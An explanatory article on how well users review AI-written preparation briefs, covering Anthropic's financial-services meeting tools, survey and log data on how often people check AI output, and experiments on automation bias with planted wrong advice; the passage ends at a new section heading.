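# Human review of AI-generated preparation material

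## What preparation material is and what it means to make the user the reviewer

Preparation material, or a brief for short, is text that an AI system writes for a person to read before a meeting, a consultation, a hearing, an exam or a decision. Examples include a financial adviser's notes on a client, a patient's list of questions for the doctor, a lawyer's hearing notes and a student's revision guide. Any of these can contain mistakes, such as a wrong date, a figure from the wrong account or an opinion attributed to someone who never held it. Many vendors say the person who receives the brief should check it for such mistakes. This safeguard, user review, differs from a check by a colleague or a second program because the reviewer is also the person who will rely on the brief.

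### A client brief, part by part

Suppose a financial adviser has a call with a retired couple whose savings she manages. Her firm has installed finance plugins for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. She types "/client-review", Anthropic's command for preparing a client meeting, and the couple's name. The command triggers a "skill", a file of written instructions for the model. Under the *client-review* skill, Claude should collect the household's members, account types, total assets, investment policy statement (the agreed target allocation, risk tolerance and constraints), last meeting date and unfinished business. It should then tabulate returns for each account and for the household, over periods ranging from the current quarter to the full history. The specified output is a one-page summary, a performance table with benchmarks, a chart of current against target allocation, recommended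 action items and an agenda, which together take up about two pages.

The material comes from several places. Anthropic's product for advisers connects to custodians (the firms that hold clients' assets), portfolio systems, planning software and the customer relationship database, or CRM, where a firm logs its dealings with each client, according to Anthropic's *Claude for financial services*. The adviser's two pages might break down like this, with made-up figures:

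| Part of the brief | Where it comes from | A claim it might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and balances | Custodian's records | The joint account holds $412,000 |
| Returns | Portfolio system, plus arithmetic | The household is up 5.1% this year, 0.6 points behind its benchmark |
| Goals | Planning software | They want to pay a grandchild's university fees from 2028 |
| Last meeting | Adviser's notes in the CRM | He was uneasy about holding so many shares |
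| Talking points and actions | Drafted by the model from everything above | Suggest moving 5% from shares to bonds |

A claim here is one statement that can be right or wrong on its own. The claims in the table can go wrong in different ways. A balance is copied, so it is most likely to be out of date or from the wrong account. The return may be miscalculated. The husband's unease is paraphrased from a note, and it may have been his wife who was uneasy. The suggested move into bonds depends on all the other claims, so errors in them carry over to it. All the claims appear in the same typeface and the same even tone.

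Other professions get longer versions. Anthropic's *meeting-briefing*, a skill for companies' in-house legal teams, draws on the calendar, email, chat, shared documents, a contract database and the CRM. Its template has sections for each participant's interests, open issues, legal considerations, questions to raise and "red lines", the positions the company cannot concede. An error in the red lines could cost the company money in a negotiation. The template ends with "Preparation Gaps", a list of whatever the model could not find or verify.

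### What the vendors promise

On 5 May 2026, Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* announced ten templates for agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. One of them, the meeting preparer, assembles client and counterparty briefs before calls. Each template bundles skills, connectors to the data the task needs, and "subagents", additional models that the main one calls on for sub-tasks.

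A firm can run the template in two ways. As a plugin, it works alongside the analyst in their existing desktop software. As a "managed agent", it runs by itself on Anthropic's platform, for work that spans a whole book of deals or follows a nightly schedule. Anthropic's *Claude for Financial Services* (2026), the guide that accompanies the templates' code, states that both versions use the same system prompt and skills. An analyst using the plugin can notice a wrong file and redirect the job, but nobody is watching an overnight run, and the adviser finds a finished document in the morning. The platform logs every tool call, though Anthropic describes that log as something for compliance and engineering teams to inspect.

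Anthropic says of both modes that users "stay firmly in the loop", reviewing, iterating on and approving the work "before it goes to a client, gets filed, or is acted on". The guide to the code takes a stricter tone, describing every output as "staged for human sign-off" and making the user responsible for verifying it. A court or regulator might not leave the responsibility there. *Claude for the financial industry*, a deployment handbook from Anthropic, places approval "before anything moves downstream".

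A version for advisers followed on 14 September. Rogers (2026), in *Anthropic's 'big deal' Claude for Financial Advisors feels the love at Future Proof*, reported the launch from an industry festival in California. Jonathan Pelosi, who heads Anthropic's financial services business, said that users will not get investment advice directly from Claude and that professionals will keep that judgement, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社 in *Anthropic进军金融顾问市场！推出新款Claude工具 对接贝莱德等机构* (2026). The plugin covers meeting preparation and includes what Anthropic calls review steps and an audit trail.

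Competitors sell similar products. In Microsoft's *Financial Services scenario*, an adviser opens a tab in Teams, the company's workplace chat program, and reads an overview of the client company and its trending topics, which Microsoft's Copilot assistant has prepared using data from the London Stock Exchange Group. Salesforce, which makes CRM software, trains users with the example of Ryan, an adviser with a client meeting in a few hours. Software has already created a record for the meeting because it was on his calendar, and Ryan "reviews the AI-generated Client Summary", which covers the client's financial health, goals, past interactions and life events. "Reviews" here seems to mean "reads" rather than "checks". The difference is easy to miss, but it matters a good deal to how much protection the review provides.

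### Why a brief fits the promise badly

The promise of user review suits a pitchbook or a regulatory filing because someone has to send or submit it. The product can include an approval step at that point, waiting for the user's consent before release, so any error stays inside the firm until the user consents. In the handbook, Anthropic is referring to such documents when it describes the work that finance teams usually bring to Claude first as work that a senior person reviews before it ships.

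Anthropic's sentence names three events, but only "acted on" applies to the adviser's two-page brief, which is neither sent to the client nor filed. She begins acting on the brief when she reads it. Once she has read that the husband was uneasy about shares, she is already planning to open the call with it, without any separate step for approving the claim.

In Anthropic's *Prepare and plan from your calendar*, a walkthrough for the version of Claude that operates a web browser, Claude reads tomorrow's calendar, searches the user's email for related threads and writes a summary of the day. It asks for approval before it clicks "send", "publish" or "submit", and in the sample it also asks before booking meeting rooms, which anyone can undo in a minute. But it presents the summary without an approval step, including the statement that a client asked about a technical limit on 12 December. The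 walkthrough also shows how to save the task as a shortcut that runs every evening at six.

A brief usually has one reader, who is therefore also its reviewer. Andrew Altfest, who runs a wealth management firm and founded an AI planning tool, defended human checking in InvestmentNews' *As Anthropic deepens its push into finance, RIA execs draw lines* (2026) by comparing the AI to an assistant whose work he would naturally want to look over first. The comparison works for a draft letter but less well for a brief, because an adviser asks for a brief so that she won't have to read the files, and checking it properly means reading them.

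Vendors sell the product on this saving. The chief executive of Advisor360°, which makes software for advisers, says advisers "should not have to spend hours reviewing client documents". Optimizely says its *Meeting Preparation agent* provides a one-page brief and gets teams "fully prepared in under two minutes". Two minutes is enough time to read a page, but not to open the prior notes, the agenda and the project files behind it. Pelosi hopes that advisers with Claude will serve more clients, which would mean each adviser had more briefs to review in the same hour of the morning.

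Some readers ask for a brief because they don't know the subject, and they have a harder time checking it. A patient who has a chatbot prepare a summary before a hospital appointment may have all afternoon to check it and still be unable to tell whether a stated drug interaction is real. Altfest lists the ability to raise someone with little knowledge to a high level as one of AI's strengths. But that person is also poorly placed to spot the AI's mistakes.

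User review can still catch some errors in briefs. An adviser who has known the couple for six years will probably notice a grandchild who doesn't exist. If the brief arrives overnight and the call is at ten, she also has time to correct an error she believed at first. But she is relying on what she already knows about the client, and she knows least before a first call with a stranger, when she needs the brief most. Using briefs also erodes this knowledge over time, because advisers used to gain it by reading the file. Brian Green, chief product officer at another advisory firm, told InvestmentNews that some tasks, such as going through trade requests, should stay partly manual because seeing the size of the numbers reminds an adviser that they are someone's life savings.

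### Four things "human in the loop" can mean

The phrase "human in the loop" means that a person takes part in an automated process, but it doesn't specify what the person does. Vendors' statements about briefs cover at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how much they require of the product and the user.

The least demanding way to make the user the reviewer is to include a warning. The legal skill includes one that briefings "should be reviewed for accuracy and completeness before use". A warning requires only that the product include a sentence and, at most, that the user see it. Anthropic put this one in the instructions to the model, and the template for the finished brief has no place for it, so the lawyer may never see it unless the model adds it unprompted.

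An opportunity to review requires more of the product, which has to deliver the brief early enough and in a form the user can open, question and change. Salesforce's Ryan has this opportunity, with a few hours to spare, and so does an analyst running the meeting preparer as a plugin. But the user doesn't have to review anything, so the arrangement still works as designed if Ryan only skims the summary in the lift.

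When approval is required, the product must stop until the user consents, usually by clicking. This constrains the software but only weakly constrains the user, who can click just as easily without reading the material. The approval must also be tied to an event. For example, a firm can require it before a brief goes into the client's permanent record or to a colleague. That protects the record and the colleague, but not the adviser, who has already read the brief by then.

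Only a check against sources compares the brief with something outside it. The user opens the custodian's statement, for example, and compares the balance with the one in the brief. To make this possible, the product has to show where each claim came from. Anthropic states that Claude can link figures and claims to the underlying data and documents "so teams can verify work before they act", and the May announcement included a connector to expert interviews that returns verbatim excerpts with links to the source. Links make checking easier, but someone still has to follow them, and a brief full of unopened links may reassure its reader more than it should.

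Anthropic's wording shifts among these. "Approving" and "sign-off" suggest a required approval, while making the user responsible for verification assumes that the user checks the material against sources. When a brief simply appears on the screen, the user in practice has only an opportunity to review it. Anyone judging such a product should therefore ask which of the four it enforces and which its makers merely hope for.

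The measures a firm chooses can make the difference even harder to see. Anthropic suggests that firms judge a pilot by the time saved and by how often users keep Claude's draft "without a meaningful rewrite". Both figures improve when the drafts get better, but also when users stop checking them, so a firm can't tell from the figures alone which caused the improvement.

### Terms for what goes wrong

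Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself. The adviser shows it if she would normally open last year's notes before a call but doesn't when she has a brief. Researchers usually measure it by giving people deliberately wrong machine advice, because the habit does no visible harm when every claim in the brief is right.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a machine. For example, the brief puts the couple's shares at 70 percent of their savings because it counts one account twice, and the adviser recommends selling some. Checking the custodian's records would have caught the mistake, because the brief gave a specific figure to compare.

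An omission error is failing to notice or act on something because the machine did not raise it, so the reviewer has no claim to check. Affinity's *What Anthropic's finance agents actually do* (2026) gives an example from private investment. The meeting preparer can assemble a founder's background, recent funding rounds and market context from public data, but it cannot report that a partner at the investor's own firm emailed the founder about another deal in 2023, or that the firm once declined to invest because the team was too thin. Affinity sells a connector for this missing data, so it has a commercial reason to stress the gap. The gap also depends on set-up, since some products start from the firm's own records. *Generate pre-meeting tear sheets from your CRM* (Valodzin, 2026) describes a brief that Claude builds from CRM data alone, which will presumably miss whatever nobody logged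 there. In either case the brief looks finished. A "Preparation Gaps" section helps with sources the model tried and failed to reach, but much less with those nothing prompted it to look for.

Headings can produce omission errors too. The sample summary in the calendar walkthrough lists three meetings under "Ready to Go (No Action Needed)", including a one-to-one with a colleague called Marcus. The entries give the time and the room or video link. If Marcus had sent an angry message on a chat system that Claude never searched, the meeting with him would still be listed under that heading.

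Overreliance, the broader term, means relying on a system's output when it is wrong, or for something the system can't do well. It includes commission errors, but it can also occur when every claim in the output is accurate. Altfest gives the example of an 80-year-old widow who may prefer simple finances to the highest possible return, a preference he thinks AI can't capture. If an adviser's brief correctly lists five ways to cut her tax bill, and the adviser spends the meeting going through all five, the adviser has relied on the brief for a judgement about the client that it couldn't provide.

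## How often users check what the AI wrote

Readers can review most briefs, but nothing requires them to, so the protection depends on how often they do. Published figures range from about 1 percent to about 70 percent, and much of that spread comes from how researchers collected the data. In surveys, people report a good deal of checking. Researchers find little of it in the messages people type to chatbots, and even less in records of the links they click.

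A planner needs to know the checking rate, which is the share of claims in a brief that the user verifies against a source outside the brief. Researchers have mostly measured related things, such as how many people say they usually check, or how often someone opens a link in an AI answer. Estimating a checking rate from these measures takes some work.

### What people say in surveys

In April 2026 the polling firm Opinium surveyed students and workers in the UK for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by the Policy Institute at King's College London. It asked the 899 students and 837 workers who used AI for study or work how often they "check or verify the output before using it", for example by looking up original sources or references.

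| Answer | Students | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 15% | 20% |
| Usually | 28% | 24% |
| Sometimes | 37% | 31% |
| Rarely | 15% | 15% |
| Never | 4% | 10% |

Only 43 percent of students and 44 percent of workers said they usually or always check what the AI wrote, though 80 percent of students said they check at least sometimes. "Sometimes" was the most common answer in both groups, and it could mean checking one output in two or one in twenty. The example in the question suggests a strict meaning of "check", but a student who only reread a revision guide and found it sensible might still answer "usually".

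The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* covers a narrower act, clicking the source links in the AI-written answers that now appear above search results. These answers resemble very short briefs. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries for the institute, an Oxford centre for the study of journalism. Among people who had seen such an answer in the past week, 33 percent said they always or often click the links, 37 percent sometimes, and 28 percent rarely or never.

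Surveys for interested parties have found similar rates. Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* that one in four ChatGPT users in the UK say they click through to links. Ipsos ran that study for AOP, a trade body for publishers, who lose visitors when people don't click.

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports a much lower figure, but as a share of everyone surveyed. Across 27 countries and territories, 4 percent of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Only 9 percent use chatbots for news, so the rate among those users is a little under half, allowing for rounding.

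The highest figure comes from a hospital survey by Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, which covered doctors, nurses and public health specialists in Timișoara, Romania, between January and March 2026. Of the 126 people in the analysis, 56 used generative AI at least weekly for clinical documents, chiefly referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these 56 estimated that they verified 70.3 percent of the outputs line by line before entering them in the record. Their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

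This question suits a planner better than the others do, because it asks for a share of outputs and sets a demanding standard. But the answer is a self-estimate by 56 people at one centre, where fewer than half of those invited returned the questionnaire. "Line by line" also describes how closely someone reads but doesn't specify what they compare each line with. And an adviser has less reason to take such care over a brief that only she will read than a clinician has over a discharge summary, which goes into a permanent record that other clinicians act on.

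### What chat logs show

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) avoids the problem of self-report by examining what users typed. It covers 9,830 conversations on Claude's website from 20 to 26 January 2026, each with several exchanges. Eleven AI classifiers each judged whether the user had shown a particular behaviour. The 11 behaviours come from a list of 24 that Anthropic regards as signs of safe and effective use. The other 13, such as being honest with colleagues about AI's role in the work, happen where Anthropic can't observe them.

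About one conversation in eight produced an "artifact", a category that includes documents, code and interactive tools. A brief written in a chat would count as one. For seven of the behaviours, Anthropic compares the 1,209 conversations that produced an artifact with the 8,621 that didn't.

| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined the work over several turns | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
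| Clarified the goal | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gave examples of a good result | 41.1% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified a format | 30.0% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Noticed missing context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned Claude's reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

The remaining four behaviours all involve giving directions. Users told Claude how to interact with them in 30 percent of conversations, specified a tone in 22.7 percent, defined an audience in 17.6 percent and asked Claude about the approach before starting in 10.1 percent.

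People who had Claude make something gave it more instructions and scrutinised the result less. The rate of checking facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, noticing missing context 5.2 points lower, and questioning the reasoning 3.1 points lower. Because the base rates are small, these are large relative drops. Fact-checking, for example, fell from 9.2 to 5.5 percent, which made it about 40 percent rarer. ThePrint, an Indian news site, mistook a drop for a rate when it reported that only 3.1 percent of users are likely to question what AI produces for them. Users questioned the reasoning in 13 percent of the conversations with artifacts.

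Anthropic offers three explanations for the drop. Users may treat output as finished because it looks polished. The tasks may differ, since someone designing a screen layout cares less about factual precision than someone writing a legal analysis. Users may also do their checking elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague.

A brief consists mostly of facts, so the difference in tasks hardly matters, but checking done outside the conversation matters a great deal. An adviser who doubts a balance will look at the custodian's website and may never mention it to Claude. She may also compare a claim with what she remembers, which Anthropic lists among the things it would miss. So 5.5 percent understates how often people check something about an artifact.

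However, the same figure may overstate the checking rate, because a conversation counts as including fact-checking even if the user queried only one fact out of fifty. The sample also leaves out conversations with only one exchange, such as when someone asks for a brief and doesn't reply. Those conversations may involve less checking. In Anthropic's comparison, users questioned Claude's reasoning in 17.9 percent of conversations when they refined the work over several turns, against 3.2 percent when they didn't. Part of that gap may arise because longer conversations have more room for questions. But length can't explain the drop with artifacts, because those conversations involved more refining than the others.

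Anthropic thinks the users skew towards early adopters who are already comfortable with AI, so they were probably not typical. The rates held fairly steady from day to day and across six languages, so they are unlikely to be the result of an unusual week.

### What people do on screen

The lowest reported figure comes from a study that tracked people's browsing. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of web visits by 900 American adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center track them in March 2025. In April, the researchers reran every Google search from that month to see which produced an AI Overview, Google's summary at the top of the results. They then looked up which page each person had visited next.

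People clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether when there was an overview (26 percent compared with 16 percent). These differences in clicking and stopping remained after adjustments for query type and individual habits, though the researchers don't claim that the overviews caused them.

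One percent is too low to use as a checking rate. The researchers could match only the first three links in each overview, and they counted a user who verified the answer with a second search as "continuing to search Google". Users also have no reason to check the answers to many searches. The typical overview was 67 words long, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, and a person who wants to know when a shop closes may reasonably read it and leave.

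In a small experiment reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots. The students had a reason to check the answers, because they were told to evaluate the accuracy of each one, but they received no instructions about the references. They hovered over or clicked on references at rates below 25 percent with every chatbot. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering and 12 percent for clicking.

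So even people asked only to judge accuracy mostly did so without opening a source. The study had only twelve students, and they may have already known some answers, such as why leaves change colour. Still, their satisfaction stayed high with Qwen, the chatbot whose references Ouyang and Narechania had rated least accurate. The researchers conclude that the students relied on whether an answer sounded plausible.

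Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and the software can log what the doctor changes before signing. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot with 31 physicians in California. Across the 960 notes with editing data, the physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words, but averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9 percent to 69.3 percent. They left 14.9 percent of the notes unchanged.

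In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, clinicians reviewed 248 drafts, adding a median of 50 words per draft and deleting a median of zero. One would expect people who had been in the room and remembered what the patient said to add missing material. A lawyer reading a brief about a meeting she didn't attend can't fill gaps from memory.

Edit rates are a poor measure of checking, because a doctor can verify every line and change nothing, or reword a sentence without verifying it. The California physicians edited about 85 percent of the notes for which the software tracked changes, but when they rated 356 drafts for errors, they had no concerns about 68 percent of them. The samples differ, but the gap suggests that much of the editing concerned wording.

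The rating exercise is itself an example of people reviewing less than they were asked to. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to rate 20 drafts, and all agreed to take part. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, but the median physician rated only 11 drafts, despite repeated reminders.

Time spent on a draft is also imperfect evidence of whether someone checked it. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, compared AI-assisted notes in 14 American emergency departments with conventional notes by the same clinicians. They found no difference in active editing time, with a median gap of 0.17 minutes. But they measured from the first keystroke or cursor placement after the draft appeared and excluded any stretch of more than a minute without activity, so the total would omit time a clinician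 spent reading the draft before starting to edit.

*For the record*, a review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. It also notes that few studies measure the burden of editing. In an experiment described in the next section, specialists spent only 15 seconds on AI referral reports. The emergency department study estimated that reading its 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds per draft, not counting time spent checking them against a source.

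### Who checks, and what prompts them

Age makes some difference to how often people say they check. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, nearly 40 percent of people aged 18 to 24 said they often click through from AI search answers, compared with 28 percent of those aged 55 and over. The students and workers surveyed by the Policy Institute at King's College London hardly differed in how many check regularly. Workers were more likely to answer "always" or "never", so an office may have a few very careful reviewers and a few people who don't review at all.

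The evidence conflicts on whether people who trust AI check its output less. Among the Romanian professionals, those with more trust in the AI's accuracy tended to verify a smaller share of its output, though the correlation was modest (−0.31, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). In the Reuters Institute's survey, by contrast, 46 percent of people who trust AI answers said they always or often click the links, compared with 20 percent of people who distrust the answers.

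The most likely reason is that many clicks aren't checks. The Reuters Institute suggests that people who trust an answer follow its links to learn more, though it also says people may come to trust the answers because the sources they open support them. In its 2026 survey, 51 percent of the chatbot users who click through to news said they want more detail. They were also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say that they click to verify the news. A firm that counts clicks on the links in its briefs will therefore count some clicks made out of curiosity as checks.

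In the Timișoara survey, users who had encountered an error that could have affected a patient's care reported verifying 74.1 percent of outputs, compared with 63.5 percent among those who hadn't. Encountering an error may make people more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors, and a one-off survey can't separate the two explanations.

Finding errors evidently isn't enough to make most students check AI's work regularly. Of the students who used AI, 85 percent had found some problem in work it produced, and 31 percent had found made-up sources, quotes or statistics, yet fewer than half regularly check. Perhaps the errors did little harm, since 55 percent said the problem was at most a minor inconvenience.

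Concern about errors differs even less between regular users and everyone else. At the Romanian hospital, 73 percent of regular users were worried about factual errors, compared with 77 percent of the others. The regular users also estimated that AI saved them 26 minutes a day. Stoiacovici and colleagues interpret their behaviour as a pragmatic judgement under time pressure, and point out that some may be checking drug doses closely and skimming the rest. That would be a sensible way to review, but the survey can't distinguish it from complacency.

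People who trust AI search answers often give convenience as the reason. One respondent told the Reuters Institute that the answer is fast and "usually close to what I'm looking for". Respondents also said they treat the AI's answer as a first pass and then look elsewhere, especially on health or politics. So someone may check an answer about a drug interaction but not one about a train time.

People also check more when they expect someone else to scrutinize the work. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny from billing staff and lawyers reported putting more effort into correcting errors and restoring missing details. Some used the AI only for the sections of a note they considered reliable. Briefs mostly don't face this scrutiny, because nobody audits the page an adviser read before a call. Employers could instead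 tell staff to check, but only about one in five of the regular users in Timișoara knew of any guidance on generative AI from their institution.

### Why the figures disagree, and what to plan on

Some of the disagreement disappears when all the figures are expressed as the share of outputs checked. If "usually" means three outputs in four, "sometimes" two in five and "rarely" one in ten, then the 837 workers in the King's College London survey give about 52 percent of outputs some kind of check. That estimate falls to 46 percent if "sometimes" means one in five, and rises to 58 percent if it means three in five.

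Suppose a check means looking up two of the 20 claims in a brief. A worker who checks half their briefs this way checks about 5 percent of the claims. A survey in which 44 percent of workers say they regularly check and a log that shows hardly any claims being checked could therefore both be accurate for the same people.

People also seem to overstate how often they click. If the 33 percent in the Reuters Institute's survey who say they always or often click did so for only half the AI answers they saw, and everyone else never clicked, about 16 percent of visits would still produce a click. Chapekis and colleagues recorded 1 percent, or about 9 percent when every click on an ordinary search result is included. The Reuters Institute calls its data "broadly in line" with Pew's tracking, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The surveys cover different countries, and heavy searchers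 may click less than light ones, but neither seems likely to explain a gap this wide.

Some people who tell pollsters that they sometimes check what an AI wrote may sincerely intend to check but not do it. In *Learning by Chatting* (2026), a study of how people look for information with ChatGPT and Google, a few participants wrote that they meant to verify what they had found but then described no checking.

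When a brief links to its sources but no check is required, a planner can reasonably assume that users will check 1 to 15 percent of its claims against a source. With 5 percent as a working figure, the adviser looks up one of the 20 claims in her brief. The lower end of the range comes from Pew's tracking, and the upper end is slightly above the 12 percent click rate of students who were told to judge accuracy. The estimate is a judgement based on studies of other kinds of text, and a firm should replace it with measurements of its own users as soon as it can.

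The 70 percent figure from Timișoara is best treated as an upper limit for professionals whose documents enter a permanent record. A planner who applied it to an ordinary brief would have to assume that people report their own checking accurately and that they check a private page as carefully as a discharge summary.

An adviser who knows her clients can exceed this range. If she already knows eight of the 20 facts about the retired couple, she checks those eight as she reads, although her memory may be out of date. With a new client, she checks only the one claim she looks up.

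## What experiments show when the machine's advice is wrong

An adviser who looks up one claim in 20 accepts the other 19 unless something strikes her as wrong while she reads. Nobody at work has a list of the wrong claims, so it is hard to observe how often readers notice one. Researchers therefore plant errors and count how many people follow them. In most of these experiments, people followed most of the wrong advice they consulted. In some, they also did better on average with the machine than without it.

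### From cockpits to mammograms

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in simulated cockpits in the 1990s. People flying with an automated aid missed events that the aid failed to report (omission errors) and followed its advice when their instruments contradicted it (commission errors). *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes the conclusion of Skitka and colleagues that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information.

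In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both kinds of error to attention. A person with several things to do pays less attention to whatever the machine seems to handle well, and trusts it more the longer it goes without a visible mistake. Both experts and novices do this. If the account is right, people supervise a reliable machine less closely than an unreliable one, which is a problem for reviewing briefs because most of their content is correct.

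Doctors have followed wrong computer advice when treating real patients. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent of cases patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

Dratsch and colleagues ran the best-known medical experiment. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) appraises it as part of a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Beside each image they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the product did not exist. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

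| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. Sánchez warns against applying the figures to clinics, because real systems make far fewer errors and nobody's treatment depended on the ratings. In a Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists working with a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Radiologists may readily follow wrong suggestions and still find more cancers if most suggestions are right.

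A smaller experiment in Sánchez's review concerns omissions. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers found a median of 71 percent when they worked alone and 39 percent with the AI. They seem to have searched less well because the AI had flagged nothing, even though it had made no false statement about these images. An adviser whose brief lists no family problems may likewise be less alert to one than if she had no brief, although a study of ten people reading images can only suggest this.

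### Wrong answers to puzzles

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people in three experiments with a chatbot, using questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

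In Study 1, 359 people each answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which appeared beside each question. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation.

People with access to the AI consulted it on a little over half the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. Overall, they answered 71.0 percent of questions correctly where the AI was set to be right and 31.5 percent where it was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8 percent for people without AI.

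The 79.8 percent figure covers only questions on which people opened the chat, and it includes people who would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway, as more than half did without AI. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wrong advice lowered accuracy. If people did as well on the questions they answered without the chat as the group who had no AI, their accuracy after consulting a wrong answer was about 19 percent, or 27 points lower than without AI. So for every 100 wrong answers people consulted, they followed about 80 and gave about 27 fewer correct answers than they would have without AI. The true reduction may be smaller, because people who turn to the AI may be weaker at such puzzles.

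Access to the AI also raised people's confidence in their answers by 11.7 points, from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale, though about half of its advice was wrong. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice, and those with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

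Study 2 gave about half of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per question. On a question without AI, accuracy was 46.9 percent without the limit and 32.6 percent with it. The effect on deference is less clear. Participants followed wrong AI answers at similar rates with and without the limit (72.3 and 74.6 percent), but an analysis pooling all three experiments found more deference under time pressure. In the pooled data, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one 6.2 percent of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 13.8 percent of the time. An adviser who doubts a figure ten minutes before a call may likewise not have time to find the right one.

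In Study 3, which had 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92.2 percent versus 87.6), so they had become more selective, not more suspicious of all advice. Shaw and Nave gave the same group both pay and feedback, so the result can't separate their effects. Someone using a brief rarely gets feedback within seconds, or at all.

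Even so, wrong advice lowered these participants' accuracy as much as anyone's. They answered 64.2 percent of questions correctly without AI and 45.5 percent with a wrong AI, a drop of about 19 points. In the group without pay or feedback, the drop was about 12 points, from 42.4 to 30.7 percent. The comparison is rough because the no-AI figures come from only one question per person. But it suggests that pay and feedback made people think harder about every question, and that they still got many wrong that they could have worked out without the AI.

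### Wrong answers to questions of fact

Most claims in a brief are facts rather than puzzles. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation. They chose details so minor that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly. Participants could always decline to answer.

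Just having the option to consult the AI changed how people behaved. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while those who could ask it declined 6 percent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 percent. Across the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with only 9.2 percent for people with it. Some people with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100, and people with it at 75.9.

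The last experiment most resembles a brief, because the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so "I don't know" was the safe choice when they were unsure. The share of wrong answers below is 100% minus the other two columns.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 35% | 27% | 38% |
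| AI answer shown, no money at stake | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, money at stake | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI answer shown, money at stake | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Paying people helped them resist the AI somewhat. In the two earlier experiments with the same payments, they also asked for advice less often. In one of these, they asked 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked it up elsewhere, so the experiments don't show how many errors a search would have caught.

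In a meeting, the practical equivalent of saying "I don't know" is asking a question. An adviser without a note on the husband's view of shares would ask him. If she reads in her brief that he is uneasy about them, she may never ask, even if she had no opinion on the matter beforehand.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

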